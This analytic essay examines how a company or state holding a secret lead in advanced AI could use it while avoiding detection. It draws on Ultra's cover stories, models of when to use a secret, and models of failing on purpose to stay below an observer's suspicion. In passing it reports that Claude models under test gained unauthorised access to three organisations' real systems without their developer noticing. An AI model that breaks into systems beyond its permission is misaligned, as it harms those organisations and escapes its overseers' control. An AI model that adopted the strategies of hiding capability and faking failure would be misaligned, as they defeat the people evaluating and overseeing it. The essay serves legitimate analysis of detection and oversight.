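# Uses of a secret lead in superhuman AI, and how likely each is to be detected

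## What a hidden AI lead is and what could reveal it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. After training and testing a model, a developer decides whether to sell access to it. The developer's staff use the model in their own work before that decision, and sometimes even if the developer decides not to sell access. Researchers call this internal deployment, whether or not the developer releases the model. Because of this practice, the best AI in the world at any given moment is probably one that the public cannot use.

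A hidden lead is an extreme form of that gap. It is an AI capability well beyond what rivals have, whose existence or size they do not know. The company or state that has it is the holder. Holders have reason to stay silent because rivals who learned of the lead could copy it, steal it, lobby against it or change whatever it exploits. A watcher is anyone who might discover the lead, such as a rival, an intelligence service, a regulator or a journalist. Watchers rely on traces, meaning anything they can observe that is more likely if the lead exists than if it does not.

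A secret lead brings its holder no benefit until they use it, and nearly every use leaves some trace. Britain faced the same problem in the Second World War with Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from broken high-level enemy ciphers.

### Three separate secrets

A holder may want to hide that the model exists, how good it is, or what it is doing, and can lose one of these secrets while keeping the others.

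In March 2026, an accidental data leak exposed Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not announced (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). Anthropic then confirmed that some early customers were already testing the model and said it was more capable than anything the company had released.

How good a model is can stay secret much longer. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. So rivals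 may know that a model exists and that a trusted outsider has looked at it, and still have little idea how far behind they are.

A company could also hide how it uses a model. It could announce the model and publish its test scores without mentioning that the model trades shares or reads a foreign ministry's mail.

Which of the three secrets matters most depends on what the holder is doing. A state that reads an enemy's cipher loses the benefit if the enemy finds out and changes the cipher, though the state might safely admit to owning an excellent model. An investment fund could tolerate a reputation for good AI as long as nobody can tell which orders come from it. For a developer that uses AI to improve AI, the secret that matters most is how well this works, because its rivals already assume that it does so but have no figure for the results.

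### Model 2, a partial case

The best evidence that unreleased models run ahead of released ones is a model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company disclosed it on August 14, 2026, in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report describes the situation as of July 15, so Anthropic was using Model 2 internally at least thirty days before the public heard of it. Its flagship model on the market at the time was Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself, and the company had no plans to release it.

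The size of the gap depends on the test. Lü (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported scores on an internal test built from 449 real research problems at Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Model 2 therefore beat the best previous score by 8 points. The test does not track general strength very closely, since Mythos Preview outscored its successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff entirely would need to score at least 85%.

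On a broad index of general capability, Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz equated that gap to roughly a month of progress. He suspected that this figure understated the lead, since Anthropic had little reason to refine the general skills of a model meant for its own researchers, and he thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's more modest assessment that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

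This was a small lead, and Anthropic does not seem to have schemed to hide it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to release. Still, outsiders learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Models that developers have kept quiet about are missing from the public record, so Model 2 gives only a lower bound, perhaps a weak one, on how far ahead a private model can be.

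It is also unclear how long the lead lasted. When Anthropic launched its 5.1 models in September, it described their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released, a comparison that excludes Model 2.

Anthropic was unsure how large its own lead was. It admitted in the risk report that its most concrete task-based tests no longer measured gains in capability, and that it was less confident in its assessment than before. Anyone in that position will struggle to guess what rivals would notice.

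Lü gave a less flattering explanation for the disclosure. In this account, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and wanted to show investors, by revealing a stronger unreleased model, that it was still at the frontier. If Lü is right, companies that need to raise money have a reason not to hide a lead, because they benefit from being seen to be ahead. Mowshowitz was more generous, and pointed out that Anthropic had published a good deal of alarming material that it did not have to. Either way, a state, or a company with no investors to impress, would have less reason to disclose a lead.

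No AI that outsiders know of today is superhuman in every field. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that even the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that point in late November. A secret AI better than people at practically everything is therefore hypothetical, and any estimate of how well someone could hide it has to come from partial cases, history and theory. A narrower hidden lead could still be valuable. For example, a model far ahead of its rivals only at codebreaking would be worth a great deal to an intelligence service.

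### Four ways a lead can come out

The holder's results may reveal its lead. A company might solve a problem that has defeated everyone else, or an army might seem to know where the enemy will be. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic didn't hide this, but the result alone would have shown that the released models were not the best in existence. A holder that wanted secrecy would have a fair amount of control, because it can choose which results to produce and can delay or withhold the most startling ones.

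Inputs are harder to conceal but also harder to interpret. Training and running large models takes chips, electricity and skilled staff, and chip suppliers, power companies and recruiters all see part of that, but they cannot see what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves customers with an old model looks much the same from outside as one that runs a secret model for the staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes publishing, among other measures, how the company divides its computing power. A lead that came from a better training method, with no extra hardware, might leave no trace in the inputs.

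People can also reveal a hidden lead. Employees talk, resign and change jobs. Contractors, early customers and outside evaluators learn things too, and any of these people can make a mistake like the one that exposed Mythos. The number of people who know tends to grow as the lead is used. This makes secrecy difficult, because the uses that are least visible from outside may involve the whole company.

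The last route is specific to AI because a model, unlike Ultra, can do things that its holder neither ordered nor noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. One of those models was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI had reported a similar case. Until then, other people's computers held evidence of an unreleased model's abilities without its owner knowing.

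### What a trace is worth

A trace counts only against what the watcher already expects. Developers build data centres all the time, so one more data centre is weak evidence of anything. Bayes' rule makes this exact. To find the probability of a hidden lead after seeing a trace, the watcher takes the probability of a lead that also produces the trace, and divides it by the total probability of the trace, with or without a lead:

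P(lead | trace) = P(trace | lead) × P(lead) ÷ [P(trace | lead) × P(lead) + P(trace | no lead) × P(no lead)]

Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain developer has a hidden lead. It then learns that the developer has bought far more electricity than its products seem to need. Suppose also that such a purchase would be 60% likely if the developer had a lead and still 30% likely if it had none, because developers often buy ahead of demand. The chance of a lead is now 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.285), or about 10%, which is hardly enough to act on.

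Now suppose the trace is a startling scientific result, which would appear 60% of the time with a lead and only 2% of the time without one. The same calculation puts the probability of a lead at 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.019), or about 61%. The result is no more likely under a lead than the electricity purchase was, but it is much stronger evidence because so little else would explain it.

A cover story, a false but believable explanation of a success, is meant to raise the estimated chance that the result was possible without a hidden lead. If the developer persuades the service that a brilliant human team had a 20% chance of reaching the result unaided, the service's estimated probability of a hidden lead falls from 61% to about 14%. Rapid public progress has a similar effect with no effort from the holder, because the more released models can do, the less a startling result suggests a secret one.

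What the watcher already believed matters just as much. Most people who follow the industry assumed that developers had better models in private, so they should have learned very little from the existence of Model 2 and much more from its scores.

### Six uses, from quiet to loud

A holder could put a hidden lead to many purposes, but six cover most of the ground. In a provisional order, from the use likely to leave the fewest traces to the one likely to leave the most, they are:

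1. Speeding up AI research inside the developer. The work stays on the company's own machines, and outsiders see only the models it later releases.
2. Intelligence analysis and strategic advice. The product is a judgement in the mind of a general or an executive. A watcher sees a good decision, which luck or able staff could also explain.
3. Codebreaking and cyber espionage. Deciphering messages that one has already intercepted disturbs nothing on the enemy's side, while entering the enemy's computers may leave records there.
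4. Trading in financial markets. Every order reaches an exchange or a counterparty, and large orders move prices.
5. Products and discoveries presented as human work. The holder has to show them to people to profit from them, and anyone may ask how so small a team did so much.
6. First use in war. The enemy feels the effect directly and has the strongest motive of any watcher to find the cause.

This order is a hypothesis based mainly on how many outsiders would observe something. That is a rough guide because, as the electricity example shows, many weak traces can matter less than a single strong one. Trading may be harder to detect than its place suggests, because some funds make a lot of money every year by skill or luck, so high profits wouldn't seem unusual. AI research may be easier to detect than its place suggests. It reveals little on any one day, but a developer that pulls steadily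 ahead will eventually want more chips to exploit the lead, or will release a product that its rivals can't explain.

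## How Britain used Ultra without revealing it

Germany enciphered most of its military radio traffic on Enigma, a machine whose rotors scrambled each letter differently from the last. From 1941 until the end of the war, Britain read much of that traffic at Bletchley Park and acted on it almost daily. The German command had strong reason to look for a breach, but never concluded that the cipher had failed.

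### From intercept to order

The Germans ran up to fifty Enigma networks at once and changed each network's settings, or key, every midnight. Bletchley had to search for the new keys every day, using machines called bombes. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, recalled in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that the staff usually had the most urgent keys by breakfast. For the rest of the day, they could read each message on those networks as soon as a listening station picked it up.

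Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944, but far fewer people in the field saw what it produced. The Allied rules of March 1944 survive in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a paper for USCIB, the board that oversaw American communications intelligence. The rules listed the permitted readers by post. At an army headquarters these were the commander, the chief of staff, the heads of intelligence and operations and a few others. Each had to read the regulations and sign a form, and lost access when they changed jobs. The rules also discouraged commanders from moving anyone who knew the secret well to a post where the enemy might capture them.

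Special Liaison Units delivered the messages. Each unit was stationed beside a headquarters but answered to Bletchley's director, and only its members held the ciphers used to send Ultra. They decoded each message, handed it to a cleared officer, and made sure it was destroyed after use. At American headquarters, a specially trained officer explained the material and watched how the generals used it. A US Army review in the records of the National Security Agency (NSA) found that these officers, mostly lawyers in civilian life, could enforce the rules on their superiors more easily because they were not on the general's staff.

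A commander who wanted to act on an Ultra message needed a second plausible source for it. The 1944 rules banned any attack on a ship or land target that Ultra had revealed unless aircraft or ground patrols had also gone to look. Orders to officers not cleared to receive Ultra could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured them. Pilots could be told only details that reconnaissance might have supplied. Under the rules, "momentary tactical advantage" was "not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of exposing the source.

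Commanders found this hard to obey. The NSA document says the temptation to use Ultra without cover was nearly irresistible at times, and that daily reminders did not fully remove it.

### Finding what Bletchley had already found

The best example comes from the Mediterranean. Italy and Germany supplied their army in North Africa by sea, and Bletchley knew the sailings from decrypts. According to Hinsley, before the British sank any of these ships, they sent an aircraft or submarine to where it was bound to see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew then radioed a sighting report, which the enemy intercepted. At two or three points in the war, the British sank between 40% and 60% of the ships that left for Africa. The Germans and Italians explained their losses by assuming that Britain had 400 submarines, when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three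 aircraft there.

The aircrews were a risk too, because men who found a convoy on every flight would start to wonder why. According to histories of Ultra, commanders therefore also sent patrols to places where they expected to find nothing.

Empty patrols make a secret source harder to detect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a search without Ultra finds a convoy on 30% of flights, while a search guided by Ultra always finds one. An observer who starts with a 1% suspicion of a secret source should raise it to only about 3% after one success, but to about 81% after five in a row. If empty patrols bring the overall success rate down to 40%, the same observer would need roughly 270 flights to reach 81%.

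Later in the war, cover was often quicker to arrange. One morning Ultra revealed many German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The air command sent a reconnaissance pilot over an area that included the woods, the pilot reported the vehicles, and fighter-bombers attacked. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories made all the medium howitzer shells for Germany's western front. The Americans destroyed both within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby so that their choice of targets would not stand out.

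Sometimes heavy bombing provided enough cover. When Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the front every day, a planner could add the village where a German division was gathering to the next list, and the extra raid would give the Germans little evidence of Ultra.

### Boniface and other invented spies

Britain also had to disguise the source within the Allied governments, because many officials who needed the information were not allowed to know where it came from. Early in the war, Britain passed off its best decrypts as reports from secret agents. Churchill called the source Boniface. According to Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, he hoped that an enemy who came across the name would take it for a master spy. Messages to General Wavell in the Middle East bore the prefix OL, which looked like the mark of a single agent (International Churchill Society,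 2013). Moscow got a different story, that high-ranking German officers were leaking secrets through Switzerland.

The invented spies hid the source well but made the information look less reliable. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker whose recollections appear in the USCIB paper, divided the readers into three groups. Some knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed the truth and were dangerous because nobody could bind them to the rules. The rest believed the cover story and threw the reports away because they thought the spies were untrustworthy. Britain had dropped this disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons.

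### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

In the Atlantic, Britain first used Ultra to steer convoys away from German submarines, or U-boats. Rerouting a convoy left no wreck for the Germans to explain, but the totals looked odd. Hinsley pointed out that the number of U-boats at sea was rising while they sighted fewer convoys. According to Deutsch, the Germans attacked only one of about fifty North Atlantic convoys over roughly two months in mid-1941.

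The U-boat command had a more specific reason for concern in September 1941, when a British submarine tried to ambush U-boats meeting at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands. The German navy reviewed the security of its ciphers the next month and found no problems, according to the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies' bibliography, which summarizes a 1985 article by Timothy Mulligan. Many more inquiries followed, and all certified the ciphers as secure, according to the publisher's summary of Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*.

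The investigators had reasons for trusting the cipher. They knew that the enemy would sometimes capture machines and key lists, but expected each capture to expose only one network for a short time. They believed that reading traffic regularly would require searching an enormous number of settings every day, which was impossible by hand, and they did not imagine Bletchley's machines. Hinsley thought the German confidence was nearly justified, since the first breaks depended on operators' mistakes and many later ones on captured material.

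The German inquiries tested Enigma's design more than its use. According to Napoleon vs Wellington's *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a history blog with footnotes, they relied on the statistics of the cipher and never tried to break real radio traffic. If so, they could not have found the operator habits that helped Bletchley break the cipher, such as repeating stock phrases. The blog is a weak source for so broad a claim, but the claim is consistent with the German navy's countermeasures in 1943 and 1944, which seem to have guarded mainly against stolen keys.

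The German cipher staff were also judging their own work. In 1943 Admiral Dönitz, by then head of the navy, put Ludwig Stummel in charge of naval communications. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Stummel's view that repeated investigations had proved Enigma unbreakable. By June Dönitz was telling the Japanese ambassador that a new Allied direction-finding system was locating the U-boats.

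Britain had encouraged this kind of explanation by spreading a rumour about a radar that could detect submerged submarines from hundreds of miles away. Captured U-boat men could pass it on in letters home from prison camps, and British airmen had instructions to repeat it to German interrogators. The Allies did have good radar and direction finding, so Britain only had to exaggerate. When an inquiry ruled out the cipher, radar was the obvious remaining explanation.

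Germany kept trusting Enigma even after a direct warning. In August 1943 the U-boat command logged a report from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma, but little followed. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), Germany's wartime codemakers accepted that Enigma had been broken only when the British government announced it in 1974.

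### The fourth rotor

In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma that used four rotors at a time instead of three. Each rotor had 26 positions, so the change multiplied the number of settings to search by 26. Bletchley could not read the U-boats' traffic again until December, after British sailors took signal books from a sinking submarine, U-559.

Losing the decrypts did less harm at first than it might have, because most U-boats spent those months off the American coast. When they returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, Allied losses rose steeply. In an earlier lecture also titled *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) credits the renewed decrypts with a marked fall in sinkings that lasted until the end of February 1943.

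The evidence that British success caused the change is mixed. Dönitz had been uneasy about security since the Cape Verde ambush, and giving the U-boats their own key reduced the number of people who could read their orders. But the October review had just cleared Enigma, and Deutsch connects the new system to the growth of submarine operations in the western Atlantic and says that it paralysed the codebreakers "unwittingly".

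The German navy also kept using its older key for signals when U-boats left port and returned, and Bletchley continued to read it. The navy would have been unlikely to do this if it had thought the cipher was broken. Suspicion probably encouraged a general tightening of security, but there is no good evidence that the Germans had discovered Ultra. Britain might well have lost access even if it had never acted on a decrypt. Formal models of timing separate this risk from the risk of losing access through use.

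### Yamamoto, Coventry and Crete

In April 1943 American codebreakers read a Japanese naval message that gave the schedule, to the minute, of a tour of forward bases by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 18 April sixteen American fighters flew more than 400 miles from Guadalcanal, met Yamamoto's aircraft near Bougainville almost exactly on schedule and shot it down.

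Shooting down Yamamoto's plane went against the spirit of the later Ultra rules. A routine patrol would rarely have been so far from base at exactly the right time. The Americans prepared a cover story that coastwatchers, the Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen Yamamoto board the plane. They also announced nothing until Japan reported his death in May. The true story still spread among American servicemen in the Pacific. But the Japanese navy did not conclude that the Americans were reading its main code, and the Americans went on reading it.

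The gamble succeeded, but one success is weak evidence that the cover was good. The target was exceptional, and Japan, like Germany, trusted its codes. Regular interceptions of this kind would have been far harder to explain.

Coventry, which German bombers devastated on the night of 14 November 1940, is often cited as the opposite case, in which Britain supposedly sacrificed the city to protect the secret. F. W. Winterbotham, who had run the distribution of Ultra, helped to popularise the claim that Churchill knew the target in advance and let the city burn. Winterbotham wrote his book from memory in 1974, and Deutsch notes its exaggerations and unchecked facts.

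Historians reject the story. Teaching History with 100 Objects, a site for British schools, explains that the decrypts showed that a large raid was coming but not where it would fall. Churchill turned back to London that afternoon, expecting the attack there. In the 1992 lecture, Hinsley found "no substance" in claims that Ultra was of any value during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41. In any case, Britain did not need to sacrifice a city to protect Ultra. It could detect the radio beams that guided German bombers, which gave it a good public reason to warn a threatened city.

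Crete is a better example of secrecy overriding defence. In May 1941 the British commander there knew where and when German airborne troops would land. Teaching History with 100 Objects says he had orders not to rearrange the garrison, because the information came from Ultra. Some historians put more weight on his own fear of a landing from the sea. Germany took the island but suffered heavy losses. Hinsley remembered that staff at Bletchley were angry at the time about how the army had used their work, but he later thought the anger had possibly been misplaced.

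### Publishing a secret: the Zimmermann telegram

Ultra's users could never quote a decrypt. A generation earlier, Britain had found a way to let the whole world read one.

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, offering help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The message travelled first to the German embassy in Washington over an American diplomatic cable, which President Wilson had let Germany use for peace talks. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, intercepted it on that cable and read enough to see its value. Publishing it could bring America into the war, but could also reveal to Germany that its codes were insecure and to Wilson that Britain was tapping American cables.

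The head of British naval intelligence, William Hall, realised that the Washington embassy must have forwarded the message to Mexico City by ordinary commercial telegraph. A British agent obtained that copy from the telegraph office in Mexico. It had a different date and heading and used an older code that Room 40 knew better. If the published text matched the Mexican copy, German investigators would look for a thief or traitor in the Americas.

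The Americans found the coded telegram in the files of Western Union, which had carried it. A British codebreaker then helped to decipher it inside the American embassy in London, so that Washington could truthfully say it had deciphered the message on American territory. American newspapers printed the text on 1 March. Hall planted a complaint in the British press that the Americans had outdone Britain's secret service. Zimmermann admitted that the message was genuine, and the German inquiry blamed a leak somewhere between Washington and Mexico City. The United States declared war in April.

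### What a working cover story needs

The codebreaking cases suggest four conditions, but the holder of a hidden lead in AI might be unable to meet all of them.

1. **A believable alternative source.** It helps if the source is real. The Mexican telegram existed, the reconnaissance aircraft did fly and Allied radar did work. An investigator who checked would find something. The source must also be ready in time. If Britain could not supply a cover story soon enough, it sometimes had to leave the intelligence unused.

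2. **Few people who know.** This has a price as well. After Pearl Harbor a committee of the US Congress found that officials had guarded their Japanese decrypts so closely that many policymakers never saw the most relevant ones. The USCIB paper quotes its complaint that they had valued the secret of the broken code above the information it produced. Ultra had thousands of insiders, but most of them saw only a small part of the work. Even this did not keep out a Soviet spy.

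3. **Successes that are not too regular.** Each sinking in the Mediterranean had its own sighting report, so an investigator who took them singly would find nothing wrong. The danger came from the total. Britain was lucky that its enemies explained the total by imagining more submarines. A watcher with a reliable count of British forces could not have done so.

4. **An enemy confident in its own system.** Bayes' rule has a blunt consequence here: if a watcher gives an explanation no chance at all, no trace will ever make it likely. Holders cannot easily create this confidence, though they can avoid disturbing it. The British navy suffered from the same fault. For years it ignored signs that the Germans were reading its ciphers, until the U-boat command sent its submarines a signal that plainly drew on British messages. Britain found out because Bletchley was reading the U-boats' traffic.

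## When using a secret advantage is worth the risk of exposure

Commanders who received Ultra had to judge, case by case, whether sinking a ship was worth the risk that Germany would change its ciphers. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod examined how people should make such decisions. He treated broken codes, double agents, spies and new weapons as examples of one problem. Each lets its owner surprise an opponent, but the surprise may reveal its source. The owner can use the secret now or save it for when the stakes are higher.

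Axelrod's solution is for the owner to set a threshold for the stakes, meaning how much there is to gain on a given occasion, then act whenever the stakes reach it and hold back otherwise. A dice game in the article's notes shows that the threshold can be set too high. The player keeps rolling until satisfied with a number, and waiting costs money. Accepting the first roll, whatever it is, earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns $8.25, the best result, while holding out for a six loses $3.

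### The price of using a secret

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev turned the idea into a formula for a state that has a way into an enemy's computers and must choose when to use it. They began by separating two ways in which a secret can die. Stealth is the probability that the secret survives to the next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence is the probability that it survives if the owner leaves it alone. The value of the secret is then

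V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where:

- V is the total gain the owner can expect over the life of the secret, in today's terms;
- s is the stakes in the current period, which the owner can see, although only the odds of future stakes are known;
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which the owner acts;
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes in any period reach the threshold;
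- G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the owner does act;
- w is the discount factor, so with w = 0.9 a gain next period is worth 90% of the same gain now;
- P is persistence and S is stealth.

If the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, the owner gains G(T) and keeps a secret worth V with probability S, for a total of G(T) + wSV. If they don't, the owner gains nothing now and keeps the secret with probability P, which is worth wPV. V is the sum of these two values weighted by their probabilities, and solving for V gives the formula.

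The same reasoning gives a rule for a single occasion. Using the secret is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so the owner should act when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the secret, which is the extra chance of losing it through use multiplied by its value.

### Three examples

Suppose the stakes in each period are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, each equally likely, and w = 0.9. Axelrod and Iliev suggested this doubling scale because the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. The persistence and stealth figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a hidden AI lead. The table gives V for each possible threshold.

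| Threshold | P = 0.8, S = 0.8 | P = 0.8, S = 0.1 | P = 0.3, S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use) | 37.5 | 11.5 | 11.54 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 12.8 | 11.74 |
| 4 | 35.7 | 14.3 | 11.76 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 15.7 | 11.4 |
| 16 | 28.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| 32 | 19.0 | 13.9 | 7.0 |

When stealth equals persistence, use adds no risk. The price of use is zero and the holder should act at every opportunity, however small.

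With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.1, an unused secret will probably last until the next occasion, but a single use will probably end it. The best threshold is 16. At that threshold, the holder acts on one occasion in three and gains about 42% more than by using the secret at every chance. The risk of waiting is a two-in-seven chance that the secret expires before a good enough occasion comes along.

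If persistence falls to 0.3, the best threshold drops to 4, because the secret will probably be gone by next period and there is little reason to protect it. A threshold of 2 is almost as good, and even the best policy earns only 2% more than using the secret every time, so it makes sense to use a lead early if rivals will soon match it.

How long an unused AI lead lasts depends largely on how fast rivals advance. A holder whose lead is about a month of progress, as Model 2's may have been, has no reason to save it for a crisis next year. Axelrod and Iliev drew the same conclusion about zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. When more people look for such flaws, someone else will find any given one sooner, so its owner should use it sooner.

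The spread of the stakes matters too. With an ordinary die, where the stakes run evenly from 1 to 6, the best threshold for the same P = 0.8 and S = 0.1 is only 3, so the holder should act on two rolls in three. Long waits become worthwhile when the stakes are enormous on rare occasions. This should worry a watcher, since an opponent's harmless behaviour in quiet times is weak evidence of what it could do in a crisis.

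Axelrod and Iliev's best example of using an advantage too early is China's halt of rare earth exports in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly stopped shipping them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China's hold on the market was publicly known, but importers had ignored how China might use it. That hold would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have waited for something more important than the captain's release.

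Chess allows a cleaner test of the threshold idea because a researcher can play the same contest a million times. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, set two weak chess programs against each other and let a far stronger one secretly choose a few of White's moves. White averaged about 0.51 points a game without help. Five interventions at random moments raised that to 0.585. A single intervention, made only when the better move would improve White's expected result by at least 0.205, raised it to 0.656. A more refined rule, which compared the gain from acting now with the gain expected from the best later chance, reached 0.705 with one intervention and 0.822 with two. Keren did not model detection and instead capped the number of interventions to represent the need to avoid suspicion. The results therefore measure the value of good timing, but not how many interventions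 a real cheat could make without being caught.

### Quiet uses make loud ones more expensive

Unlike a single break-in tool, a hidden AI lead can be used in several ways at once. The rule s ≥ w(P − S)V still applies, but each use has its own stealth, S. A use that adds no risk is always worth making. The income from it also raises V, so the stakes must be higher to justify any riskier use.

In the second example, P = 0.8 and the loud use has a stealth of 0.1. If the holder can also earn 10 in every period from a perfectly quiet use, such as help with its own research, the secret is worth about 40 instead of 16, and the best threshold for the loud use rises from 16 to 32. If the quiet use earns 20 a period, the holder should never make the loud use, because even stakes of 32 don't make up for the value it would put at risk.

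These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. A company that earns steadily by using its lead internally has a growing reason to avoid spectacular uses, while a state that needs the lead only for a war has much less reason to avoid them.

### Failing on purpose

The chance of using a secret advantage undetected depends on the holder's past successes, so it shouldn't be treated as fixed. One success can pass for luck, but ten in a row might raise suspicion. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a watcher who keeps track of these successes. In each period, the holder can correctly guess the watcher's next move and earn 1, or feign ignorance and earn nothing. The watcher believes the holder has some fixed chance of guessing right but isn't sure what it is.

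Wang described that uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It works as if the watcher had already seen α successes and β failures. After x further successes and y further failures, the watcher's estimate of the holder's success rate is

(α + x) ÷ (α + β + x + y)

Once the estimate exceeds a limit, c, the watcher breaks off for good.

Suppose α = 1, β = 8 and c = 25%, so the watcher starts with an estimate of one in nine, or 11%. A first success raises the estimate to 20%, and a second in a row raises it to 27%. The watcher then leaves, and the holder has earned 2.

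If the holder deliberately fails after the first success, the estimate drops to 18%. The next success brings it to exactly 25%, and the watcher stays. One more success takes it to 31% and ends the game, but the holder has earned 3. The extra success comes later, so failing once is worthwhile only if the holder's discount factor is above about 0.62. Above about 0.82, the holder does best to keep the game going forever by failing three times for every success, so that the estimate never passes 25%.

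Impatient holders therefore use the advantage as much as they can and get caught, while very patient ones limit their use of it forever. Less obviously, a moderately patient holder fails on purpose for a while and then exploits the advantage. This happens because the watcher's initial belief leaves some slack, so the holder gives up less for the first extra success than for later ones.

Some observers stop dealing with people who succeed too often. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes researchers who bet real money with online bookmakers. Within a few months, the bookmakers were severely limiting their accounts, in most cases refusing the bets or offering to accept less than the fixed $50 stake, and the researchers gave up.

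Wang acknowledged that the model's watcher mechanically counts successes without considering why they fall where they do. Anyone who looked at the order would probably notice the patient holder's routine of three misses and a hit, repeated forever. In the model, every success is also equally valuable. Wang noted that if the rewards varied, a holder might sensibly pass up a small gain even when taking it wouldn't push suspicion over the limit.

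Faking failure convincingly is harder than choosing how often to fail. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) had 1,001 adults play Battleship or Hangman, sometimes with the answer in plain sight and instructions to play as if they couldn't see it. Human judges picked out the pretend games 51% of the time, no better than chance. But in Battleship, the number of misses varied much less from game to game than in honest play, because pretenders avoided very lucky and very unlucky games. A simple statistical classifier told the two kinds of game apart 72% of the time in Battleship and 60% in Hangman. A holder with a superhuman AI could presumably fake the variation too, so the study is better evidence about people than about machines.

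*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) studies a predator creeping up on prey that reasons about the deception, in a forest that makes random sounds. The predator can step when a natural sound hides its footfall, or step in silence and make a sound of its own. If the prey starts out unsuspecting, the predator may be able to step only when natural sounds hide it. The forest then sounds exactly as it would if it were safe, so the prey has nothing to detect. If the prey starts out suspicious, the predator has to make some extra sounds, and these can no longer look random. In the cases Noor and Payró analysed, there must be streaks of sound that become more likely to continue the longer they last.

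The holder of a secret AI lead can lower the risk of exposure by taking gains only where an innocent explanation already exists, as Allied planners did when they added a village to a day's bombing list. This is safest against observers who aren't yet looking for signs of a secret lead.

### Waiting for the target to relax

In Axelrod's model, the owner waits for higher stakes. Waiting can also make the secret more valuable, because a target who feels safe stops hiding things. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models this as a game. Each period, a target learns a fact, such as where it should attack, and sends a message about it. Sending a false message lowers the target's payoff by c, because misleading orders also confuse its own side. A spy may or may not be able to read the messages. If it can't, it always takes a cautious middle course. If it can, it may either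 do the same or act boldly on the message, and bold action always reveals that it can read the messages.

The target can't be sure whether anyone is listening. When it is suspicious, it sends some false messages, so a spy who acts on what it hears risks making a mistake. Each quiet period lowers the target's suspicion, which makes its messages more truthful and acting on them more tempting. Once suspicion falls to a threshold c or below, the target always tells the truth and a listening spy always strikes. Above c, the spy strikes with some probability, which keeps the timing unpredictable.

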